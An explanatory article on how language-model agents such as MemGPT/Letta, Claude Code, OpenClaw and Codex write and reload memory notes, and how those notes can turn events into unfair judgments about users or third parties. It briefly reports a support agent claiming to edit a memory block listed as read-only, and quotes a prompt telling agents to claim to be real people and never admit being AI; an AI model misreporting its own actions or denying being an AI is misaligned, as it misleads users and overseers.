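# Self-edited memory in language-model agents and the judgments it records about users

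## What it means for a model to keep its own notes about people

A large language model is a program that reads text and writes text in reply. An AI agent is a language model with tools that let it, for example, search files, run commands or send messages. Some agents also keep notes that the model can read in later conversations. In some of these agents, the model itself decides what to add, change or delete, which makes the notes self-edited memory.

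Much of what an agent has reason to note is routine, such as the command that builds a project or a user's preference for short answers. But notes about the work easily become notes about the people doing it. When a user gives an agent a false report, the agent could write down the report, the correct facts, a guess at why the user gave it, or a judgment of the user. The agent may then begin a later conversation with that entry in its context.

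### Why nothing carries over by itself

Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to text, and ordinary use doesn't change them. OpenAI's developer guide *Conversation state* describes each request as "independent and stateless", meaning that the model keeps nothing from the exchange. A chat seems continuous because the chat software resends the earlier messages with each new one, so at the tenth message the model processes the first nine again. OpenAI will store the history for developers who do not want to resend it, but it still bills them for all the earlier text at every turn, because that text counts as input.

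*Using the Messages API* describes the same arrangement for Anthropic's Claude models. Developers can send Claude earlier replies that it never wrote, and it continues the conversation with no record of its own to check them against.

A model's context window is the text it can take into account when it produces its next output. The window has a maximum size, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). A session is one run of a model with a fresh context. When a session ends, its text does not carry over to the next one unless software has stored it and puts it back.

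Perrier and Bennett (2025) argue in *Position* that language-model agents lack the persistence people expect of an ordinary agent. They grant that adding earlier conversation to the prompt makes replies more coherent, but the underlying model stays stateless. The agent's apparent persistence depends on how someone selects, summarises and appends the old text. If that text is incomplete or altered, an earlier decision can vanish or turn into its opposite.

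Suppose someone quarrels with an agent on Monday and comes back on Thursday with an unrelated question. If the software stored nothing from Monday, Thursday's session treats them as it would treat a stranger who asked the same thing. If Monday's session left a note and Thursday's session loads it, the quarrel can affect the answer, but only through what the note includes.

Information can also pass between conversations in two other ways. Some products keep whole transcripts and let the model search them. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* describes a search that retrieves passages from the old chats themselves. The second way is through training. According to OpenAI's *Your Year with ChatGPT*, the company may use chats and saved memories to improve its models if the user has a certain setting switched on. Training shapes a later version of the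 model and mixes one person's chats with a great many others, so it seems poorly suited to passing on an opinion about one particular user. Still, because of training, "nothing carries over" is less strictly true of a model's successors than of the model itself.

### Who writes the notes

The text a later session reads can come from the user, from a separate process the provider runs, or from the model in the conversation.

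Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, starts every session by reading instruction files named CLAUDE.md, which users fill with coding standards and project rules. A table in Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* lists "You" as the writer of these files and "Claude" as the writer of a second store called auto memory. Users can also have Claude draft an instruction file or add a sentence to it, but they asked for that text and can be expected to know roughly what is in it.

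A provider's extraction process runs separately from the conversations it draws on. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes a background process for ChatGPT that goes through many past chats and synthesises memory for later chats to use. The user doesn't have to ask for anything to be remembered, and nobody has to decide during the conversation what to record.

In the third arrangement, the model writes the entry itself, usually by calling a tool while it works. *MemGPT* (2023), the paper on an early agent of this type, calls the memory edits "entirely self-directed". Claude Code's auto memory also works this way. Anthropic says Claude decides what to save based on whether the information would be useful in a future conversation.

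ChatGPT's chat model also wrote the older "saved memories" itself, using a tool named bio. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected 2,050 of these entries from chat histories donated by 80 users and examined the user message just before each one. Only 4% of those messages explicitly asked the model to remember or forget something, whereas OpenAI had said that saved memories relied on "strong cues" such as an instruction to remember. The method may explain part of the difference. Dash and colleagues searched for trigger words, and the ones they name are English, but 48 of the 80 participants lived in Germany, Italy, France or Spain, so the search may have missed requests in other languages. It would have to have missed a very large number, though, for users to have initiated most of the entries.

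Products can switch between having the model write notes during a chat and having a background process write them. OpenAI has moved ChatGPT from notes written during the chat towards background synthesis. Anthropic has moved its Claude apps in the opposite direction. The older version rebuilt a summary of the user's chats every 24 hours, while in the newer one, Anthropic says, Claude saves individual topics during the chat.

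Self-edited memory is the most interesting arrangement for studying judgments about people because the model that writes the notes also takes part in the conversation. When a user corrects the model, contradicts it or gives it wrong information, the model writes its note from the same context as its reply. A background process reads the conversation afterwards, often together with many others. Either might write harsher notes about the user, and knowing the mechanism is not enough to tell which would.

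### Four kinds of entry

Entries about people differ in how much they add to what the person said or did. A quotation records the person's exact words. An event note reports what the person said or did without interpreting it. An inference states something the person did not say, such as a mood, a motive or a level of skill. A judgment evaluates the person's honesty, competence, motives or conduct.

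Inferences and judgments can both mention a user's motives, but a judgment also evaluates the user. "The user wanted to finish before the weekend" is an inference, while "the user cut corners to finish before the weekend" is a judgment. Judgments can also be favorable. "The user is scrupulous about testing" is a judgment too, and it could lead the model to skip a check in a later session that it should have made.

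The categories that products use don't separate these kinds of note. Claude Code, for example, sorts its notes by topic, labeling them user, feedback, project or reference. A note about the user's expertise would go under "user" whether it quoted the user or recorded the model's judgment of them.

A reader cannot always tell from an entry whether it is an event note or an inference. Dash and colleagues' paper includes a ChatGPT memory that the user "has a fear of failure", particularly over major career decisions. This is an event note with the attribution missing if the user told ChatGPT so, but an inference if the model gathered it from the way the user wrote about jobs. The wording would be the same either way, so only the conversation behind the entry could show which it is.

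### The tests that were never run

An invented case makes the differences easier to see. A user tells a coding agent, "The tests passed, go ahead and merge." (To merge is to add new code to the main version of a project.) The agent opens the log of the build server, which in this project is the only machine that can run the tests. For this change the log lists the test step as skipped. The tests never ran, so the user's statement was false. The agent does not merge, points out the problem, and the session ends before the user replies. The agent could now leave any of these notes:

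| Kind | Entry |
|---|---|
| Quoted statement | 3 March, user: "The tests passed, go ahead and merge." |
| Event note | On 3 March the user wrote that the tests had passed. The build log for that change lists the test step as skipped. I did not merge. |
| Inference | The user assumed the tests had passed and did not look at the log. |
| Judgment | The user lied about the tests. |

The quotation is the most faithful to the user because it keeps their exact words and the instruction to merge. But it omits the log, so on its own it is also the most misleading about the code. A later session with only this entry would have some reason to believe that the change had passed its tests.

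The event note gives a later session both facts and the conflict between them, and anyone with access to the log can check the entry. It omits the user's exact wording and any explanation. It is also not perfectly neutral, because the agent chose to put those two sentences side by side and a reader will probably suspect something. Adding that the user had not yet replied would make the note fairer.

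The inference is useful because it suggests showing this user the log next time. But it leaves out both the statement and the skipped step, and its wording doesn't mark it as a guess. The log does not record what the user looked at, and "The user was in a hurry" would fit the same evidence about as well.

"The user lied about the tests" goes further, because in ordinary usage a person lies when they assert something they believe to be false and mean the hearer to believe it. The transcript shows that the user made the assertion and the log shows that it was false, but neither shows what the user believed or intended. The user may have seen a green tick for a different step, opened the results for another change, or repeated what a colleague had told them. The log would look the same in any of these cases as it would if the user had lied.

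An honest mistake would be much harder to believe if the server's records showed that the user's account had switched off the test step a minute before the message. A note describing the event could include that fact, so a reader could see how strong the case was. A note that records only the judgment would read the same with or without that evidence. It lacks provenance, the record of which session, whose statement and what evidence a note came from.

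A model could also go further and write "the user is dishonest". That turns a single event into a trait and makes the entry relevant to every later conversation with this person, including those unrelated to tests.

### Why people care

A note may be unfair to the person it describes, who may not be the user. Anthropic lists "the people and places in your work and life" among the things Claude remembers. If the user in the example had blamed a colleague, the agent could have written a note about that colleague, who never spoke to the agent and has no settings page on which to find the entry. In the current Claude apps, deleting a conversation does not remove the memory entries that came from it, although users can delete those entries one by one. An accusation could therefore remain in memory after the user has deleted the only text that would let anyone dispute it.

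Notes can also improve or worsen the help an agent gives later. An agent with no record of the skipped tests might accept the same assurance next week, so some record is useful. But notes go out of date. In an example from OpenAI, a user at home asks for take-out and gets a list of all-night restaurants in Singapore, because a stored memory still has them on a trip that is over. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, warns that a summary written months earlier can override fresh evidence because the system retrieves it more strongly. An old note about a user's reliability could likewise override evidence that they have since become careful about tests.

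Whether an agent could carry a complaint about someone from one session to another, as people do, depends partly on what counts as the agent. If it is the model, then by Perrier and Bennett's argument it carries nothing between sessions, and a complaint in a later session comes from text that somebody or something supplied. Ding and colleagues count the whole system as the agent, meaning the model together with its stored state, and that system can act in one session because of what happened in an earlier one. A stored sentence is weak evidence about whether anything like resentment accompanies the complaint. On both accounts, a complaint can persist through notes only if the model writes it down, the entry survives later rewriting, a new session loads it, and the model then treats the person differently because of it.

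## How MemGPT and Letta agents edit their own memory

MemGPT began as a way around small context windows. In 2023 the standard GPT-4 model could take in about 8,000 tokens, enough for a developer's instructions and roughly 140 short messages, which a talkative user could get through in a day. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley borrowed a solution from computer operating systems, which keep the data a program is using in fast memory and move the rest to disk until the program needs it. In MemGPT, the context window serves as the fast memory and a database serves as the disk. The model decides what to move between them and moves it by calling functions. To call a function, it outputs a line of structured text naming an operation, which the surrounding software then carries out.

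### What the model can read and what it can write

*MemGPT* describes three kinds of text inside the context window and two stores outside it.

| Part | Who writes it | When the model reads it |
|---|---|---|
| System instructions | The developer | Every time it runs |
| Working context | The model, through function calls | Every time it runs |
| Message queue | The surrounding software | Every time it runs, until a message drops out |
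| Recall storage | The surrounding software | When it searches |
| Archival storage | The model, through function calls | When it searches |

The instructions, which the model can't change, explain the stores and list the functions. Working context is a fixed-size piece of plain text, meant for key facts about the user and for the character the agent plays. The queue holds recent messages, system warnings and the results of function calls. Every message also goes into recall storage automatically, so the model can't keep one out or reword it.

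To record an opinion of someone, a model would therefore use working context or archival storage. Text in working context is in the prompt for every reply, while an archival entry enters the prompt only when a search retrieves it.

### What happens as the context fills

The software counts tokens and, at a warning level (70% of the context window in the paper's example), adds a message about "memory pressure" to the queue. In the first version of *MemGPT*, this message tells the model to save "any important information from the conversation" before the software trims the history. The model can then copy information into working context or archival storage, or do nothing.

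When the window is full, the software evicts a batch of old messages, for example half a window's worth. It then has a model write a new summary from the evicted messages and the previous summary, and puts the result at the head of the queue. Because each summary partly summarises an earlier one, detail is lost. The original messages stay in recall storage, but the agent has to search for them. A summary could also introduce a characterisation of the user without any decision to record one.

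The warning leaves the model to decide what is important. In one of the paper's illustrations, the agent asks a student what attracts him to Formula 1 and sailing, and he replies with a few words about speed, thrill and adrenaline. After the warning arrives, the agent writes "Key Personality Trait: Enjoys high-speed, adrenaline-rush activities" and gives motor racing and a video game as examples. It leaves out sailing and records a remark about hobbies as a personality trait. This inference is harmless, but the software would also have accepted "Key Personality Trait: careless with facts".

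One user message can trigger several operations. After the model outputs a function call, the software checks that the call is valid, runs it and returns the result or an error to the model, such as a notice that working context is full. If the call includes a flag for another turn, called a heartbeat in MemGPT, the software immediately runs the model again with the result in its context. This lets the agent search old messages, read the results and edit a note before replying. Without the flag, the agent waits for the next event. That event may be a timer, so a MemGPT agent can also edit its memory when nobody is talking to it.

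### One edit, from message to prompt

The February 2024 revision of *MemGPT* illustrates editing with a user who has a boyfriend called James. On 7 February the user mentions that James baked a birthday cake, and after a memory-pressure warning the agent adds "Boyfriend named James" to working context. On 14 February the agent asks how James is doing and whether there are special plans. The user answers that the two of them have broken up. The edit then runs as follows:

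1. The software adds the user's message to the queue and saves a copy in recall storage. It joins the instructions, the working context (which still has "Boyfriend named James") and the queue into one text and gives that to the model.
2. The model outputs a call to `working_context.replace` with two pieces of text, the old entry and "Ex-boyfriend named James".
3. The software checks the call and swaps the old text for the new.
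4. The agent tells the user it is sorry to hear the news.
5. The next prompt includes "Ex-boyfriend named James", and so does every later one until the model edits the line again.

All that has changed is a few words in a text that the software will keep putting in front of the model.

The new entry is accurate, but it leaves out when the couple separated, who told the agent, and that an earlier entry gave James a different status. The old messages about him are still in recall storage. In another scene in the paper, the agent searches there for "six flags" and finds a message from months earlier in which the user recalled meeting James at an amusement park of that name. James has never spoken to the agent. If the user had called him a liar during the break-up, the agent could have written "lying ex-boyfriend named James" by the same steps.

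The first version has a similar scene in which the agent has stored "I watch horror movies", the user objects, and the agent replaces the line with "I like romantic comedies." The new entry records the right preference and doesn't mention the disagreement, as one would hope. But the Berkeley team chose these scenes to show the mechanism working, so they can't show how often a model would write a worse entry.

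### The 2023 test of conversational memory

To test whether this memory system helps an agent remember, the MemGPT team used Multi-Session Chat, a dataset of conversations in which people play fixed characters over five short sessions. They added a sixth session containing a single question about an earlier session. A separate language model wrote the questions, with instructions to avoid any that could be answered from the character descriptions. The sample question is where two friends had lunch on the day they went surfing, and the answer is Taco Bell. Another model judged whether the agent's reply agreed with the reference answer.

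In the 2023 version of *MemGPT*, GPT-4 answered 63.0% of the questions correctly when it had a summary of all five sessions, and 79.2% when it had a summary of four and the full text of the fifth. MemGPT reached 82.4%. The revision a few months later has a much more dramatic set of numbers:

| Model | Alone | With MemGPT |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 38.7% | 66.9% |
| GPT-4 | 32.1% | 92.5% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 35.3% | 93.4% |

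MemGPT's lead over plain GPT-4 is about three points against the stronger comparison in the first version of the paper and about sixty in the second. *AUGUSTUS* (Jain, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a later agent that borrows from MemGPT, describes the plain models in the revision as working from a summary of the earlier conversations. That doesn't explain why GPT-4 with a summary scored twice as high in the first version. The safer reading is that searching old messages helps, but how much depends heavily on what text the other model is given.

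The test also measures little of what agents write about people. In the 2023 runs, MemGPT found its answers by searching recall storage, the word-for-word record. The judge scored those answers and not the agent's notes, so an agent with a block full of unfair remarks could have scored just as well.

Results also depended on the model. The Berkeley team found that GPT-3.5 often got the function calls wrong and that versions of Llama 2 sometimes called functions that did not exist. Jain and colleagues repeated the test with an open model and measured how much of the reference answer's wording appeared in the reply. MemGPT scored 0.405 with that model, compared with 0.814 with GPT-4 in the original paper. All of these models are old now, so the scores are weak evidence of how current ones would perform.

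In a smaller experiment in the first version of the MemGPT paper, the team had MemGPT open a new conversation and measured how closely its greeting matched known facts about the user. With working context, the closest match scored about 0.82, the same as a human-written greeting. With recall storage alone, it fell to 0.749 because the agent generally didn't search before greeting the user. Text that is always in the prompt can affect an agent's first words to a returning user, but an entry in a searchable store probably won't unless something in the conversation leads the agent to look for it.

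### The human and persona blocks

Letta, the agent platform that grew out of MemGPT, divides the editable text in the prompt into memory blocks. Each block has a label, a description of its purpose, a value (the text itself) and a size limit. Letta traces the idea to the original chat agent, which had a "human" block for information about the user and a "persona" block for the agent's own character. An agent that tells someone it prefers vanilla ice cream can record this in its persona block and give the same answer next month.

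Letta's *Memory blocks (core memory)* shows how a block appears to the model, with the description first, then the character count and limit, then the text. The sample human block records that the user is named Alice, works as a software engineer and prefers concise answers. The samples allow 5,000 characters per block. Letta's older guide, *Understanding memory management*, gives a default of 2,000, about a page of typing.

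A limit like that could favour judgments, because they are short. In the example of the skipped tests, the event note takes about 130 characters and "The user lied about the tests" takes 30. An agent short of space could fit four such judgments in the space of one properly described event. It is a guess that models save space this way, but the prompt shows them the character count at every turn.

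Letta's tools change a block in three ways:

- **Inserting** adds text. In the original code, a function named `core_memory_append` puts the new text on a new line at the end of the block.
- **Replacing** swaps one passage for another. The old passage has to match exactly, and replacing it with nothing deletes it.
- **Rethinking** discards the whole value and writes a new one.

The older guide lists `memory_insert`, `memory_replace` and `memory_rethink` as the successors to the original functions. `memory_rethink` is the riskiest for an entry about a person, because the block loses anything the model leaves out of the new text. While condensing a block, a model could reduce a two-sentence note about an event to a three-word judgment of the user, and the sample code would store the new text without comparing it with the old.

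Archival memory is harder to edit. The same guide lists default tools for adding and searching entries, but none for changing or deleting them. If an agent with only these tools stores an accusation and later learns it was wrong, the agent can add a correction, but a search might return the accusation without the correction.

### What a block's description lets in

According to Letta's guide to blocks, an agent decides how to read and write a block mainly from the block's description. The default description of the human block is that it "stores key details about the person you are conversing with" for "more personalized and friend-like conversation".

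"Key details about the person" covers a name, a job and a birthday, but it could as easily cover "gets defensive when corrected" or "tends to claim work is finished when it isn't". The description neither requires nor excludes such entries. Someone who has watched a user misreport test results might reasonably consider it a key detail that this user's reports need checking. The mention of friendship may discourage harsh entries, but people also form opinions of their friends, and a model told to be friend-like may write more personal notes than one told to keep a project log.

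Developers can write their own block descriptions. A description that limited a block to facts the user had stated, each with a date, would give the model much less reason to record a judgment, although it couldn't prevent one. A block's label can also encourage judgments. Letta suggests adding a block named `emotional_state` and promises that developers will "watch agents start using" such blocks. The name doesn't specify whose emotions the block should record. If an agent takes it to mean the user's, the block serves as a standing prompt to infer how the user feels.

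A block's label is a poor guide to its contents. In *How does memory work in Letta?*, a thread on Letta's forum, the company's support agent Ezra describes its own memory, including a block named `user_behavior_patterns`. The only entry Ezra quotes from it is product advice, roughly that shared blocks suit people who build up knowledge bit by bit, although the block's name suggests opinions about customers. Ezra says the entry was written after a user pushed back and turned out to be right, and it contains no complaint about that user.

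The agent quoted only one entry, and it chose which one. Ezra's account of its own edits is also questionable. It lists its core persona block as read-only, then responds to a complaint about its style by saying it is updating its persona block. It may have a second persona block, but an agent's statement that it has changed its memory isn't evidence that the stored text changed. Confirming the change would require checking the block itself.

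### The prompt's claim about sentience

The original instructions for MemGPT agents describe the ability to edit long-term memory as "a key part of what makes you a sentient person". PromptHub's *System instructions example for Letta (formerly MemGPT)* reproduces the prompt, and Jain and colleagues print an adapted version with the same phrase.

A developer wrote the prompt's remark linking memory editing to sentience, and the software gives it to the model as input, so an agent that tells a user it is sentient because it edits its memory may only be repeating its instructions. The same prompt tells the agent that it is a real person and must never admit to being an AI, which makes the remark hard to read as a report of anything the developers had found out. In one sample greeting from *MemGPT*, an agent playing a character mentions "brewing up a fresh pot of tea on my end", which nobody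 would take literally. The prompt is not evidence for or against such a system having experiences.

The prompt gives the model a role when it writes its notes by asking it to imitate the awareness people have when talking to a friend. It also describes archival memory as a place for "reflections, insights, or any other data", which is broader than "key details" and could easily include an opinion of the user. A model playing a person who reflects on their friends would probably write more inferences than one playing a filing clerk. Neither *MemGPT* nor Jain and colleagues tested this by comparing notes written with and without these parts of the prompt.

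### Letta in 2026

Letta keeps much of MemGPT's original design. An independent source-code review titled *Letta*, last checked in May 2026, describes the same three layers: editable text that is always in the prompt, a searchable message history, and an archive that the agent can write to and search. As in the original design, the model chooses an edit, and the software checks its form, saves it and rebuilds the prompt. The software can reject a malformed edit or a change to a read-only block, but it cannot check whether an entry is fair or worth keeping.

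According to the review, a memory entry may not point back to the messages that justified it unless the model wrote the reference into the text.

Developers can pair an agent with a second one that reviews past conversations in the background and edits the first agent's memory blocks. The first agent still talks to the user but loses its own memory-editing tools, so if it argues with the user, the second agent writes the description of that argument.

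Several agents can also share a block. A company might attach one block about a customer to a sales agent, a support agent and a billing agent, and all three would have its text in their prompts at every turn. Letta presents this as a way to keep agents up to date, and it does that for facts such as a delivery address, but it spreads judgments just as easily. If the support agent writes that the customer is dishonest, the billing agent reads this before its first exchange with them, without having seen the conversation behind it. If the three agents then agreed about the customer, they would seem to have reached the same view independently, even though only the support agent had formed it. This is an inference from how sharing works, and no one has reported finding it in a real customer's block.

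Shared blocks can also lose corrections. Letta warns that when several agents or programs change a block's full text at the same time, the last write overwrites the others. If one agent adds the customer's explanation while another is rewriting the block from an earlier copy, the rewrite can delete the explanation and leave the accusation in place. Making the block read-only would stop agents from adding accusations, but also from removing existing ones. A developer can avoid some of this by giving each person a separate block, as *a digital person for bluesky* describes for Void, a public agent on the social network Bluesky. This keeps notes about different people apart, but the notes can still be unfair.

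Letta's biggest change since MemGPT has been to move memory from database blocks into files. Letta's *our next phase* describes replacing special memory tools with general ones, such as the command line, that work on ordinary text files. According to Letta's *MemFS*, each memory is a text file with a description at the top, and the software loads every file in a folder named `system` into the prompt on every turn. Moving a note about someone into that folder therefore has much the same effect as writing it in the old human block.

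New agents in Letta Code, the company's programming agent, use files by default. As of June 2026, Letta still listed an exception, where agents that developers run on their own Docker servers keep the older blocks. When a developer switches an existing agent to files, the text in its blocks moves into them, including any notes about people.

The files sit in a git repository, a store that programmers use to track changes to code. Edits made on one computer stay there until the agent commits them (records the changes) and pushes them (sends them to the main copy). They then become part of its memory everywhere. Git also keeps earlier versions, so a developer could see that a line changed from "Boyfriend named James" to "Ex-boyfriend named James", and when. The reason for the change would be only in the conversation unless the agent had also written it down.

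## How agents keep memory in files

Several other current agents keep their notes in files, which needs little extra software. A programming agent can already open and edit files, so its developers only need to give it a folder for notes and show it some of the contents when a session begins. These agents differ mainly in who controls the folder and how much of it loads automatically.

### Anthropic's memory tool

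The memory tool is for developers who build their own applications on Claude. It gives Claude a directory named `/memories` and six commands:

| Command | Effect |
|---|---|
| `view` | Lists the directory or shows the text of a file |
| `create` | Makes a new file |
| `str_replace` | Swaps one passage for another, or deletes it |
| `insert` | Adds text after a given line |
| `delete` | Removes a file, or a directory and everything in it |
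| `rename` | Renames or moves a file or directory |

According to Anthropic's *Memory tool*, the developer's application carries out these operations. `/memories` is a prefix that the application can map to a folder for each user or to entries in a database. The developer therefore decides where the notes are stored, who can read them and whether they are available in later sessions. If an application uses one directory for all its customers, a note about one customer can appear in another's session.

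The developer also decides what happens when Claude tries to create a file that already exists. Claude's description of the command says it "creates or overwrites" a file, while Anthropic's reference version returns an error, and Anthropic accepts either behavior. If an application overwrites the file, Claude could, in a single call, replace a page of dated events about a customer with one sentence of opinion.

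When a developer includes the tool, Anthropic's software adds an instruction to the prompt: "ALWAYS VIEW YOUR MEMORY DIRECTORY BEFORE DOING ANYTHING ELSE." It also tells Claude to record its progress as it works, because its context might be reset at any moment. MemGPT gives its model a similar warning, but only when the context is nearly full.

### One write and one later read

Anthropic's documentation includes a sample request to save a fact about a customer and another for help with a customer's ticket. Put together, with an invented file name, they would run as follows. In the first session:

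1. The user writes, "Remember that customer Acme Corp prefers email follow-ups."
2. Claude calls `view` on `/memories`, and the application returns an empty listing.
3. Claude calls `create` with the path `/memories/acme_corp.md` and the text "Prefers email follow-ups."
4. The application saves the text and reports success.

A few days later, in a second session:

1. The user asks for help answering a ticket from Acme Corp.
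2. Claude calls `view` on `/memories`. The listing gives the name and size of `acme_corp.md` but none of its text.
3. Claude calls `view` on the file, and the application returns the saved line.
4. Claude drafts the reply as an email.

Claude reads a note only if it chooses to open the file, and it has little more than the file's name to guide that choice. In Anthropic's example, the directory has two files, one with customer service guidelines and one with refund policies, and Claude opens only the guidelines. A badly named note could go unread for months. Claude also sees the file names whenever it lists the directory, so with a file called `difficult_customers.md`, it would see a judgment about those customers before opening the file. Anthropic's examples include no such name, but the tool would accept one.

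The user in this example is an employee, and the note is about someone else. If the employee had complained that Acme exaggerates its problems, Claude could have saved the complaint with the same command. A colleague who asked for help with Acme's next ticket might then get a colder draft without knowing why.

For long software projects, Anthropic recommends planning the files in advance. The first session creates a progress log and a checklist of features, and later sessions read both before starting work. Claude should mark a feature as complete only after testing it end to end. In the skipped-tests case, a log that followed this rule would list the change as untested. That would be enough for the next session to run the tests, and the log wouldn't have to mention the user.

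### Claude Code's auto memory

Claude Code stores its auto memory on the user's computer, by default in the folder `~/.claude/projects/<project>/memory/`. The folder contains an index named `MEMORY.md` and a topic file for each memory, with names such as `user_role.md` or `feedback_testing.md`.

At the start of every conversation, Claude Code loads the first 200 lines of the index or the first 25KB, whichever comes first. Anthropic's current documentation and its June 2026 version both give these figures. Spread over 200 lines, 25KB allows about 125 characters a line, so the index has room for many short entries. Claude opens topic files only when it needs them.

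When the index gets close to a limit, Claude Code reminds Claude to keep one line per entry and move the detail into topic files. This could separate a judgment from its evidence. Suppose Claude writes a careful event note about the skipped tests, saves it as a topic file and lists it in the index as "user misreports test results". Every later session on that project would begin with the index line, but only a session that opened the topic file would see the date and what the build log showed. "Skipped tests, 3 March" would be shorter and fairer. We can't tell from the loading rules how often Claude writes either kind of index line.

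Auto memory normally covers one repository on one machine. If a user argues with Claude on one project, the notes from that argument won't load in another unless the user has set the projects to share a folder. Colleagues working on the same code from other computers have separate notes.

The instruction files that people write can reach many more people, because teams usually share a project's CLAUDE.md along with its code. If a user had Claude add a complaint about a colleague to that file and then shared the file, the complaint would load for everyone on the project, and the colleague would be able to read it.

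The contents of auto memory have also changed. In June 2026, Anthropic described them as build commands, debugging insights, notes on how the code is organised, style preferences and work habits. According to the current documentation, Claude skips anything it can work out from the code, including the code's architecture and past debugging fixes. Of the four remaining kinds of note, one covers the user's role, expertise and preferences, and another covers corrections the user has given. Leaving out what the code shows is sensible, but it probably means that a larger share of the notes is about people.

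Auto memory is on by default in local sessions. When Claude saves notes, the user sees a message such as "Saved 2 memories", which gives the number of notes but not their text. To read them, the user can type `/memory` and open the folder. Claude Code also adds the time of the last write to any memory file that has a standard header. This timestamp can help a reader find the session behind a note.

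However, the session's transcript may be gone, because Claude Code deletes old transcripts after a set period. It keeps memory files until the user or Claude removes them. A note can therefore outlast the conversation it came from, as in the chat apps, but in Claude Code this can happen without the user deleting anything.

The Claude chat apps now keep memory in files too. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* describes a list of short files, sorted by topic, that users can read, edit or delete in their settings. Claude Cowork, an agent for tasks such as drafting reports and budgets, uses the same files. Users who allow Claude to remember sensitive topics, such as their health, get a notice each time it saves something about one.

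### OpenClaw's workspace

OpenClaw is an agent that people run on their own machines and can connect to chat services. OpenClaw's *Memory overview* explains that the model remembers only what it saves to disk and that "there is no hidden state". The files are in a folder called the workspace, and four kinds matter most here:

- **`SOUL.md`** describes the agent's character, tone and boundaries, much like Letta's persona block.
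- **`USER.md`** is the counterpart of the human block. It covers the user's preferences, communication style, relationships and current projects, in at most 4,000 characters.
- **`MEMORY.md`** is for lasting facts and decisions that don't belong in the user's profile.
- **Daily notes**, one file per date, are for observations and details of ongoing work.

The first two load in every session. According to OpenClaw's *Agent workspace*, `MEMORY.md` should load only in the agent's main private session, not in group chats. When the user starts a new session, OpenClaw also loads the notes for that day and the day before, and the agent has to search for older ones. An irritable remark about someone in a daily note would therefore stop loading automatically within two days, unless the agent or OpenClaw's background process copied it into `MEMORY.md`.

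Entries in `USER.md` are written as commands. One sample in OpenClaw's *User model* is "Prefer concise progress updates during implementation work." A statement like "The user lied about the tests" is awkward to write in this form. An agent could still write "Always check the build log when the user says the tests passed", which is more useful and much fairer, but this entry still expresses doubt about the user and omits the event that caused it.

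A date on the entry would help someone trace that event, but OpenClaw's documentation contradicts itself on whether to include one. *User model* and *USER template* put an observation date on each command, while *Memory overview* and *Agent workspace* specify commands without dates.

Before OpenClaw compacts a long conversation (replaces it with a summary to free up space), it also runs a silent extra turn that reminds the agent to save important context. This feature is on by default. With the standard memory software, the agent can only add to the daily note during this turn. The chat doesn't show that the agent wrote anything, though the user could find the new text by opening the file.

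### Codex, Deep Agents and Hermes

Users of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, have to switch memory on. OpenAI's *Memories* advises teams to keep essential rules in AGENTS.md, an instruction file that people write, and to treat the agent's memories as an aid to recall. Mem0's *how memory works in codex cli*, from a company that sells memory software, describes a background process that summarises earlier sessions and writes the memory files. Unlike Claude in Claude Code, the model in the conversation therefore doesn't write the notes as it goes.

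According to *Codex CLI Memories* (Vaughan, 2026), that process produces a file named `memory_summary.md`, which Codex adds to the prompt of later sessions with a budget of about 5,000 tokens. Codex also has a larger file, `MEMORY.md`, which the agent has to search. Claude Code loads its own `MEMORY.md` automatically.

Deep Agents is a LangChain toolkit for building agents. An agent built with it changes its memory files with an ordinary file-editing tool, usually during the conversation. The developer chooses the storage and whether each user has a separate memory or the memory belongs to the agent. LangChain explains that when memory belongs to the agent, the agent reads and writes the same file in every conversation. A remark about one customer can then be in the prompt when the next customer arrives, so a single agent can spread a judgment between users. This differs from Letta's shared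 blocks, which can spread a judgment between agents.

Nous Research's *Persistent Memory* describes a limit of only 1,375 characters for Hermes Agent's file about the user. That is enough for about ten entries as long as the event note on the skipped tests. Hermes loads the file only at the start of a session, so if a user gets the agent to correct an unfair entry, the old wording stays in the prompt until the next session, alongside the conversation in which the user objected.

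### The tools compared

| Tool | Who writes the notes | When | Where they are | What loads automatically | Is the user told? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's memory tool | Claude | During a session | Storage the developer controls | No files, but the prompt tells Claude to check the directory first | Depends on the application |
| Claude Code auto memory | Claude | During a session | The user's machine, normally one folder per repository | First 200 lines or 25KB of `MEMORY.md` | A message gives the number of notes saved |
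| OpenClaw | The agent and a background process | During a session, before compaction and in the background | The workspace on the machine that runs the agent | `SOUL.md` and `USER.md`, `MEMORY.md` in private sessions, and two days of notes in a new session | Not during the silent turn, but the owner can open the files |
| Codex memories | A background process | After a session | The user's machine | `memory_summary.md` | The user has to switch the feature on |
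| Deep Agents | The agent | During a session by default, or in the background | Storage the developer chooses | Memory files that the developer sets to load at the start | Depends on the application |

LangChain's default memory prompt for Deep Agents includes sample exchanges in which the agent says it is saving something. Developers can change the prompt, and a model may not always follow the samples.

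### Who can open the files

Anyone with access to the files can read these notes in a text editor, and access depends on who controls the machine or the storage. In Claude Code, the person the notes describe can usually read them, because the user owns the computer. A shop's customers can't open the directory that its support agent writes to unless the shop builds a page for them. An employer can set the location of Claude Code's memory folder by policy, and so might be able to read what Claude has noted about an employee's expertise. By default, OpenClaw creates its long-term memory file so that only the account running the agent can read it, which protects the owner but also prevents anyone else the file describes from reading it.

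The people described in an agent's notes may not know that the notes exist. To show what Claude's memory can do, Anthropic gives the example of Claude already knowing how a user's manager "likes updates written". A Codex feature called Chronicle builds memory from what is on the user's screen, which could well include messages from other people.

Giving each person a separate file only partly solves this. When several people share an OpenClaw installation, each can have a personal `USER.md`, and OpenClaw loads one for each session. OpenClaw describes this as "prompt selection, not filesystem secrecy", because the agent's file tools may still be able to open the others.

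Text files are also easy to move. OpenClaw can import the notes that Claude Code and Codex have written, but not the transcripts. A sentence that Claude wrote about a user can then reach a different agent, perhaps running a different company's model, with no conversation to check it against. OpenClaw keeps imported notes out of the text that loads at the start, so the agent would find the sentence only by searching.

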